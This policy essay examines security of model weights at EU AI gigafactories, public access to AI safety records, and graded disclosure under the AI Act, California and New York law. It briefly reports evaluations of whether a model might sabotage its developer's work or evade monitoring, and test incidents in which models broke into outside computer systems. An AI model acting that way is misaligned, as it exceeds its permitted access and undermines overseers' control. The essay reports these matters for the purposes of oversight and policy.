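The most important defence for a company renting somebody else's machine is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields the running model so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. A company could then train on EuroHPC's equipment without having to trust EuroHPC's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt this technology next, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

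Limits on outgoing data slow a thief down because the weights are so large. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabit per second, the 4.4-hour transfer takes 185 days. Most people who use a model need only its answers, which are tiny, so the limit might barely affect them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this, and some thought such limits both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits are also a problem for a training facility, because its customers need to take their finished models away, and from the outside a legitimate transfer of 2 terabytes looks much like a theft.

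RAND calls the levels a rough tool, not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

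### What laboratories meet in 2026

In March 2026, a non-profit task force advised by security staff from the main laboratories published a first draft standard for the top level, SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want laboratories, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

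Under the draft, a laboratory would develop and train its models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights there, in sealed enclaves that run only approved code. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. Only staff who had passed the strictest vetting could enter the secure areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs.

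Thiergart and colleagues admit that some of this is not yet possible. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, protecting a model in memory depends partly on the host computer's processor, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level.

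Laboratories' current defences are well below this. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the security standard the company adopted with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which roughly matches RAND's third level. The company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends about SL4 for the whole industry once models can significantly help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic won't commit to this on its own, because it thinks that if careful developers paused to improve their defences, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

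In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met even that level. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But in its August risk report, Anthropic had already said that the most sophisticated insiders and state hackers were outside the scope of its safeguards, and that no leading developer could stop them. The dispute is therefore about whether the companies have reached SL3, as nobody claims they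 have reached SL4.

Hackers without state backing are also a concern. In September, researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give hackers access to its weights, but it is still worrying.

A sceptic could argue from this that if the laboratories can't keep out a determined state, EuroHPC won't do so by withholding an evaluation. Defenders of secrecy can answer that weak security is a reason to be more careful about publishing its details, and that most would-be thieves have far fewer resources than a state. This is a good answer for documents that describe the defences, but its strength for other safety records depends on whether they would help a thief at all.

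The public also knows about these weaknesses partly because Anthropic published a risk report and former officials spoke to a newspaper. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, responded that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Outsiders can press for that only if they know roughly how good the defences are.

### Why a shared public facility is harder to secure

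RAND wrote for AI developers, which choose their own staff, suppliers and investors. The partners in a public facility have much less freedom in these choices, and several features that make the facility useful to the public also make it harder to guard.

A gigafactory has to give many customers access at once while keeping each one's files from the others. Most of the site could not meet SL5, because SL5 requires a network that nobody outside can reach and customers connect from outside. Academic supercomputers have already had trouble with a large and changing set of users. In May 2020, intruders broke into machines in several European countries, and centres including those in Edinburgh and Jülich, where JUPITER now stands, shut off access while they dealt with the intrusions.

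Visiting researchers also make weights harder to protect. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be safe only if the number of people authorised to access them were cut to the low tens. A public machine may have thousands of users, who come and go with their projects and belong to institutions that the operator can't inspect. They aren't authorised to access another customer's weights, but they have accounts on the system that stores those weights.

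The number of owners matters because SL4 includes vetting investors and anyone else with influence over the organisation. At Móra la Nova, that would mean vetting all six consortium members, and elections could change who runs the two public ones.

Public buyers also have to publish specifications and treat bidders equally, and losing bidders can challenge the result. A private laboratory trying to reach SL5 could quietly buy from one supplier it trusted, but a public authority would usually have to justify that choice in writing, and somebody could then request the written justification.

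Finally, no single body keeps all the records. The hosting entity has the logs, EuroHPC receives the yearly audit report and usage data, and the public governance body and paying states have their own minutes and correspondence. Each must protect its own computers, and each has its own officials who answer requests. An official in one agency may release a page without knowing what another agency released last month.

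A public facility can still be secure. The US Department of Energy's weapons laboratories run nuclear simulations on government-owned supercomputers, on classified networks. They can do so because they restrict access, whereas EuroHPC is funding gigafactories so that more people can use them. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on features such as shielded rooms and secure hardware because owners can't add them at short notice. The gigafactories haven't been built yet, so a consortium that is still drawing up its plans could include some of these features.

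### What the gigafactory tender requires

The tender's security conditions are mostly meant to keep foreign governments out. EuroHPC JU requires qualified staff of the hosting entity or the consortium's coordinator to run the critical services, such as system administration and maintenance, from within the EU. The coordinator must be under European control. Data from the facility's core activities, including logs and other technical records, must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state.

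Operators must also screen users throughout the site. The public governance body will monitor which types of users get access and how well the screening works, and it may suggest further measures. Subcontractors from outside the EU may take part if the bidder shows that they won't give a foreign government access.

For sensitive work, such as research with both civil and military uses or simulations of critical infrastructure, the operator must add stricter measures, including strong physical security and full alignment with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors. NIS2 requires organisations to manage their risks and to report significant incidents to national authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. It requires protection in proportion to the risk but doesn't specify which attackers an organisation must be able to stop, so compliance doesn't correspond to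 one of RAND's levels. The reporting requirement also gives public bodies more incident records.

The tender's minimum requirements do not include handling formally classified information, so a consortium could win with a site that could not lawfully store any. RAND's top security level calls for protection equal to that of top-secret material. The tender's lower standard is understandable in a facility for start-ups and researchers, but a government expecting somebody to train an exceptionally dangerous model there would have to ask for much more.

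Large anchor customers that run their own part of the machine are responsible for governing the data in it, while the operator must prevent leaks from the underlying infrastructure. These customers' services may also fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. This arrangement could help protect against theft, since a big cloud company probably has a better security team than a new consortium, but the public partners would have to take much of the company's security on trust.

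EuroHPC will also accept gigafactories spread over several sites, in one or more countries, as long as they work as one technical system. The draft SL5 standard would make that difficult for the most valuable models, because it requires each enclave to stay in one facility and leaves open whether anyone can protect a long-distance link against a state. A company that wanted the highest level of protection would probably have to train at one site and give up the chips at the others.

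The residency rules can help keep a log away from a foreign court, but they do not prevent access requests. If EuroHPC has a copy of the log in Luxembourg, where it is based, the resident of Lisbon can still ask for it.

### Harmless documents in combination

According to the combination argument, which lawyers often call the mosaic argument, officials should sometimes withhold a document that is harmless on its own because a reader could combine it with others and learn something harmful.

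Take the job of 10,000 chips for 60 days from the first section, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose EuroHPC releases the usage figures with the customer's name blacked out. The public governance body releases minutes showing that it approved one foreign company's access for the same two months. The company has announced a model with 200 billion weights but has kept the amount of training data secret. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, a competitor can work out

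(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens.

The company had told nobody that it trained on roughly 17 trillion tokens. EuroHPC and the governance body each made a reasonable decision about the document they were considering.

Training methods are particularly exposed to this kind of leak because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a single conversation can give some of them away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels from weights to the know-how behind them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned several years' worth of them at once could skip a great deal of work.

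Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole. They mean it for a company's own staff and systems, but the principle fits the combination argument well. An access law lets one person request information from EuroHPC, the host state and the hosting entity, then combine what those bodies have kept separate.

The argument could justify withholding any document, because any document might reveal something in combination with another that the official has never seen, and nobody can prove otherwise. An agency that accepted it without limits could refuse to release canteen records on the ground that the number of lunches shows how many engineers are on site. The argument is much stronger when officials can name the other documents and say what a reader would learn by combining them, as in the example above. Even then, the information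 may matter only to competitors. For example, the number of training tokens is a commercial secret, but knowing it doesn't help anyone steal the model.

If several agencies can each release one piece of information, they could also solve part of the problem by consulting one another before they answer requests. EuroHPC might then release usage figures by quarter instead of by job, which would still show the public how much of its computing time was used.

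### Private partners and the ARIA exclusion

Companies may also stay away from a public facility because they don't trust its officials to keep their secrets. EuroHPC's tender argues that industry will move its most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if it is certain of keeping exclusive control over its data and models. That passage is about foreign law, but a company might object just as much to losing control of a document through European law.

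Developers publish some safety records, but they prefer to choose what to leave out. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* omits text that would make misuse easier and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighs its benefit to the public. If EuroHPC held the full report, its officials would have to make those cuts. Anthropic would have no veto and would have to go to court if it thought they had missed something.

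It is hard to say how many companies this would deter. Medicine and pesticide makers give confidential studies to European agencies that are subject to access laws, but they have to do so to sell their products, whereas an AI developer can rent computing elsewhere. No consortium had submitted an offer for a gigafactory by October 2026, though the size of the investment is a more obvious explanation than Regulation 1049/2001.

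Legislators can remove the worry altogether by exempting a body from the access law. In 2022 the UK Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and left it outside the Freedom of Information Act. ARIA funds ambitious, risky research and started with a budget of £800 million.

Ministers said that ARIA would be a small organisation and that its staff should spend their time on research instead of answering requests. They wanted it to move quickly and take risks that an ordinary research funder would avoid. They also pointed to other oversight. ARIA would publish annual reports and accounts, and the National Audit Office would examine its spending. The government department responsible for ARIA and the universities ARIA funded would still have to answer requests for the information they held.

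Critics, including opposition members of Parliament and the Campaign for Freedom of Information, replied that an agency with so much public money and freedom needed more scrutiny than most. The Freedom of Information Act already had exemptions for commercial interests and for requests that cost too much to answer. The critics' most awkward point for ministers was that DARPA, the American defence research agency on which they had modelled ARIA, is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act and has still taken plenty of risks. Opposition members tried to bring ARIA under the British Act but did not have the votes.

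ARIA is a useful precedent for secrecy because it shows that a legislature will sometimes accept a complete exclusion from transparency law. It is only a loose precedent, because ministers mainly wanted to save a small staff from paperwork, whereas a gigafactory's partners would want to protect models and trade secrets. A complete exclusion also withholds more than that protection requires, since the public loses the right to see travel expenses and grant decisions along with anything a thief or competitor could use. EuroHPC could not easily get the same treatment, because the EU treaties give the public a right of access to the documents of the Union's bodies.

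## The case for graded disclosure: full records for regulators, summaries for the public

Ministers defended ARIA's exclusion partly by pointing to the auditors who would still examine its spending. Graded disclosure applies the same idea to AI companies. A regulator and a few vetted reviewers read the complete safety records, the public reads a version without the dangerous and commercially sensitive passages, and nobody outside the developer gets the weights. The Lisbon resident would receive a summary of the evaluation without asking for it, and someone outside the company would have read the parts she couldn't see.

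Some developers favour this arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, now has a team at Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have all put some version of graded disclosure into law. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer reviewers they have chosen over strangers with a statutory right of access, but the legislators don't share that interest.

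### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the template that the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer names its main public datasets, says whether it licensed private data, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer. The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders who want to know whether a model was trained on their work. The template doesn't require safety test results, so residents may not find them in the summary.

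Officials can see much more. Developers must keep technical documentation on the training process, the number of operations, the training time and the energy consumption, with an exception for some open models. Above the threshold for systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the developer's tests, their results and any attempts to make the model misbehave. The AI Office gets this documentation when it asks for it, and until then it has no copy for the public to request. The office can also test a model through the developer's interface, without a copy of the weights.

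Reports of serious incidents must reach the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of weights that has not yet caused harm is hard to fit into that definition.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

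Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit serious risks, and then a report on each model. The AI Office receives both without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more working days if it gets an interim version. The report gives the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, the evaluation results and any reports by outside evaluators. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's responses from each evaluation. These examples help the AI Office form its own view of the results, but the pathogen-making step in the Lisbon case would probably appear in them too.

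The public gets much less, because signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safety or security measures. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so one that wanted to publish very little could probably defend that.

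The third draft of the code would have made RAND's SL3 the minimum for weight security. The final text lets each developer define which attackers its defences should stop, as long as those attackers include insiders and outsiders without state backing. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, vet staff who have access and get outside reviews of its defences. None of these requirements apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

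A company training at Móra la Nova would therefore have to list the consortium's disks in its register and get enough information from the operator to show that the disks were secure. The register would be very useful to a thief, so it should stay with the developer.

The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach (including the theft of weights), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The reports go to the AI Office, and the code doesn't require anyone to publish them.

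### Whether Article 78 can defeat a request

Developers send these documents to the AI Office on the understanding that officials will keep them confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. The protected interests include trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security. Authorities must also request only what they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects the information from access requests as well as theft, because the right of access covers only existing documents.

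Suppose the Lisbon resident gives up on EuroHPC and asks the Commission for the model report. The Commission probably can't refuse by citing Article 78 alone. The article requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and Regulation 1049/2001 is Union law that gives effect to a treaty right. The AI Act also doesn't give Article 78 priority over that regulation. In *Commission v Agrofert* (2012), a dispute about merger files, the Court of Justice held that when neither of two regulations has priority, an institution must apply each in a way that is compatible with the other.

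The General Court's reasoning in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006) helps the resident even more. The judges said that information can't count as a professional secret if the public has a right of access to documents containing it. On that view, the Commission must first find an exemption in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, and the duty of confidentiality covers only what the exemption covers.

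The Commission can still cite Article 78 as supporting evidence that legislators expected developers to hand over sensitive material and wanted them to be frank. The article may also strengthen the presumptions that EU courts apply to investigation files. But the resident keeps her right to partial access and, where the exemption must be weighed against the public interest, her argument that the public interest favors disclosure. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on Article 78 yet, so a Commission lawyer could reasonably hope that they will give it more weight than this.

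Article 78 would help EuroHPC even less. If a company sent EuroHPC its evaluation with an application for computing time, EuroHPC would receive it as a provider of machines, with no role in applying the AI Act. The Commission might then have a duty under the article to keep a document confidential, while EuroHPC would have no such duty for an identical copy.

### California and New York

California's legislature left less room for argument. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The 10,000-chip job in the first section used a fifth of that computing power. A large gigafactory in its first phase, with all 40,000 chips on one job, would reach the threshold in

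10²⁶ ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 72 days.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm ZwillGen, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as the permitted grounds for redaction. A developer that redacts material must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

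The public therefore gets a firmer promise of safety results in California than in the EU. SB 53 also penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explains, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal a developer's best model and the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. Under the EU code, a signatory would have five days to tell the AI Office.

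Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the bill digest quoted by the law firm Sidley Austin describes a confidential channel for these. California residents can't get the summaries or the incident reports through an access request, because both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are reports by employees who raise concerns, according to the bill text published by the news organisation CalMatters. This exemption is enough on its own to refuse a request, whereas Article 78 leaves the decision to the EU's access regulation. The exemption covers only these documents, so an evaluation held by CalCompute would need its own exemption, if CalCompute holds public records at all.

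Officials may still share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also report annually on incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. Only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered in full, so the office may struggle to say anything informative without revealing which company was involved. The legislature's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), present reporting mainly as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities, which depends little on how much the public learns.

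New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments aligned most of it with SB 53. Its thresholds and its duty to publish a framework are similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have suited graded disclosure better. It counted the theft of weights as an incident if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

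### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of graded disclosure, because METR has seen both the full and the public versions. Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text from its 2025 pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance. METR (2026) also saw and assessed the redacted passages in a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. These reviews gave readers an outsider's assurance that the hidden text didn't change the overall picture.

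Reviewers are more useful when they disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR found that its summary had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

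The October and November reviews covered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with redactions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

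The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

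Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next assessment, which involved much more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

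METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore can't check much of the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress.

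The same access allowed METR to check what Anthropic had told the public in August about the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. Using the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

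In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both the October and November reviews, the private material made Anthropic's position look less comfortable than the public account did, without overturning Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk. This is good evidence for letting reviewers see everything, and it suggests that a company shouldn't be the only author of the public summary.

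Preparing for a reviewer can also help a company find things it has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems, and reported three in July 2026. While collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

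### A summary that the public cannot check

Under graded disclosure, the public has to trust someone else's reading of records it can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this even though she works on METR's investigations. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, and there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Published evidence would let outside scientists reach their own view and let rival companies copy a safety practice that works. It would also make a careless or overly friendly evaluator easier to spot.

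In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The November assessment gives this last point some support. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

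Supporters of graded disclosure can reply that the public wasn't going to get the full evidence anyway. Without METR, readers of the August report would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" with no reason to question it. Because METR could say that the redactions mattered, readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. Cotra also accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and the METR report she offers as a good example left out its prompts and code. She therefore disagrees with the graded view mostly about how much evidence to publish and who should decide.

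I think the answer depends a good deal on the reason for a redaction.

Hardly anyone wants instructions for misuse published. Information that "could accelerate other AI developers" is also worth money to the company, although someone who fears a race between developers could call keeping it secret a safety matter. Anthropic declined to give the unredacted METR report to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. If Anthropic agreed, elected representatives could check the evaluators' judgement without giving the evidence to competitors.

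The European Union's AI Office can compel a developer to hand over documents, but it has no duty to publish its own assessment of a model. In the United States, METR publishes its assessments but sees only what a company agrees to show it. A public facility could try to combine the AI Office's power to compel disclosure with METR's practice of publishing assessments.

### Terms for a contract or a statute

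A public body that pays for computing can ask for safety information in return without waiting for a new law. EuroHPC could write such terms into a hosting agreement or into the conditions for using the public share of a machine. The deadline for gigafactory bids has passed, and procurement law limits how far EuroHPC can change the deal, so conditions on the public share are probably the easier route for the first phase. To bind the consortium's other customers, EuroHPC would have to require the consortium and any cloud reseller to pass the terms on.

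The contract should set dates for publication. A developer might publish an evaluation summary on the day it releases a model, a fuller redacted version within 90 days, and an account of any serious incident within 30 days of containing it. Linking the first date to the release avoids revealing a training run that is still under way. Some companies keep their strongest models for internal use, so the contract would also need a fallback date, such as six months after training ends. The operator could publish quarterly figures on security incidents at the site.

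When a developer submits a document, it should mark each passage it wants to keep confidential and give a reason. Since 2021, EU food law has required this of companies seeking approval for a new food additive, which must identify the confidential parts of their studies when they apply and justify each claim. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the rest and rules on the claims. Such marks would help EuroHPC meet its deadline of 15 working days, but they wouldn't bind it, because it has to apply the exemptions in Regulation 1049/2001 itself, whatever a contract says.

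The marks should also expire. Two years seems reasonable for commercial information, and the developer should have a right to renew if it gives fresh reasons. In *BaFin v Baumeister* (2018), which concerned a German financial regulator's files, the Court of Justice held that commercial information normally loses its secrecy after five years unless the company shows that it still matters, but five years is a long time in AI. Passages that would help somebody make a weapon need periodic review rather than automatic expiry, because a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous long after the model that described it is obsolete.

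An independent panel could settle disputes about the marks. Its members would need technical knowledge and experience of access law, and they would have to see the full documents. METR's experience suggests that the panel should have the right to say publicly when a redaction affects its conclusions. A developer shouldn't be able to choose the members, veto their report or cut off their access before they finish. The facility could pay for the panel with a small charge on all computing time, so that no company hires its own reviewer.

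A panel might become a way round the access law. If its members read everything on the developer's premises and take no copies, there are fewer copies to steal, but the public may have no document to request. To avoid this, the contract could require the developer to give EuroHPC at least the redacted version. By contrast, the operator should store weights only on the customer's behalf, have no right to use them, and delete every copy within a fixed period after the job ends.

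No contract can change the exemptions, but legislators could by copying a rule on pollution. Regulation 1367/2006, which covers environmental information held by EU bodies, deems the public interest in disclosure to override commercial interests when the requested information relates to emissions into the environment. Officials therefore do not weigh one against the other. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), the General Court applied this rule to unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, and annulled EFSA's refusal to release parts of them.

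A similar rule for AI could cover the results of tests for dangerous abilities and records of serious incidents, while leaving training methods under the ordinary commercial exemption. The emissions rule doesn't affect the public security exemption, and an AI version shouldn't either. The pathogen chapter in the Lisbon case could then stay secret, but the company could no longer withhold the overall findings on the grounds that they would help its rivals.

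The comparison with pollution works best for models that a company has released, since the public is exposed to them without choosing to be. It is weaker for a model that has never left the developer's servers, though an incident there could still hurt outsiders. Legislators would also have to define safety data tightly, because developers test their models for almost everything. Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network went to court in 2011 over a file on glyphosate, and much of the case concerned what "relates to emissions" meant. They won a broad reading of "emissions" from the Court of Justice in 2016, but the General Court decided in 2018 that the file didn't qualify.

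## Which AI records access laws reach

The judges in the glyphosate cases could debate what "relates to emissions" meant because the Commission held the file. Much of what people want to know about an AI model may never reach a public body, in which case the question of weighing secrecy against the public interest doesn't arise. This is a difficulty for the disclosure view, which tends to assume that public funding creates public records.

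Article 30 of EuroHPC's founding regulation applies the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, to documents "held by the Joint Undertaking". The law therefore covers documents EuroHPC holds, regardless of who owns the machine they are stored on. EuroHPC could own 17% of the chips at a site without holding any of the files there.

Having the right to demand a document doesn't count as possessing it either. Article 28 of the founding regulation requires EuroHPC's contracts to allow audits and on-the-spot checks by the Commission, EuroHPC, the EU's Court of Auditors and its fraud investigators. Suppose an auditor reads a security log at Móra la Nova and leaves it there. The Lisbon resident can ask for the auditor's notes and report, but not for the log. If the auditor emails a copy of the log to EuroHPC in Luxembourg, EuroHPC has received it and the resident can ask for it too.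 People who worry about theft therefore have good reason to prefer on-site inspections.

EuroHPC might also have the evaluation and deny it. The EU courts presume that such a denial is true, but a requester can rebut the presumption with evidence. In *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it didn't have them. Press interviews with both people indicated that the messages had existed, and the Commission hadn't credibly explained why it couldn't find them. The Lisbon resident could make a similar argument if she found a contract clause requiring a company to send EuroHPC its evaluations.

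### What a gigafactory sends to public bodies

The gigafactory rules and tender documents show which papers will reach the public side.

| Paper | Who receives it | What it may reveal about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders | EuroHPC | Which AI companies plan to rent capacity, and how much |
| Framework contract and specific contracts | EuroHPC, for itself and the national authorities | Services and prices, but little about models |
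| Technical audits before each phase | EuroHPC | Whether the chips and the site work as promised |
| Quarterly payment claims | EuroHPC | How much computing the public side received |
| Yearly audit report and usage data | EuroHPC's governing board | Use of the EU's share of the time |
| Requests to approve foreign access deals | The Commission and the paying states | Some foreign customers and their plans |

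The tenders may be the most revealing of these records. EuroHPC JU gives bidders credit for letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers, and asks them to analyse their risks, including security breaches. A tender could therefore identify an AI developer and the number of chips it wants long before the developer trains anything there. It won't contain an evaluation of the resulting model, because the model won't exist yet.

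Under the rules adopted by the Council of the European Union, a gigafactory's hosting entity has to report yearly usage data only for the EU's share of the computing time, which is about 17% at most. A commercial customer that ran 10,000 chips for 60 days on the consortium's share wouldn't appear in the data. For the yearly usage data, at least, the combination argument for secrecy is weaker at a gigafactory than at JUPITER, because EuroHPC won't have figures on most of the large private training runs.

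The contract doesn't appear to fill the gap, judging by EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a slide presentation to prospective bidders in June. The hosting agreement is a 78-month framework contract, with specific contracts under it for each purchase. The public governance body can ask for information about planned changes to the contractor's legal, financial, technical, organisational or ownership situation. The slides were preliminary and their list of the body's tasks was open-ended, but every task listed concerned the contractor rather than the models that customers train.

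EuroHPC has no seat on the governance body, so it may not have the minutes. The body is part of the gigafactory and isn't a separate EU institution. The Lisbon resident would do better to send her request to the Commission, which Regulation 1049/2001 names directly, or to one of the national authorities under that country's law. They might even hold an evaluation, since a foreign developer that needed the body's approval for an access deal might attach its safety tests to reassure the members, who would each then have a copy.

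National governments will hold fewer of the bids. EuroHPC JU says in its FAQ that member states will have no role in evaluating tenders, so that the selection is fair. A ministry will still hold its own funding commitment and its agreement with EuroHPC, which must cover the state's computing time, reporting and audits.

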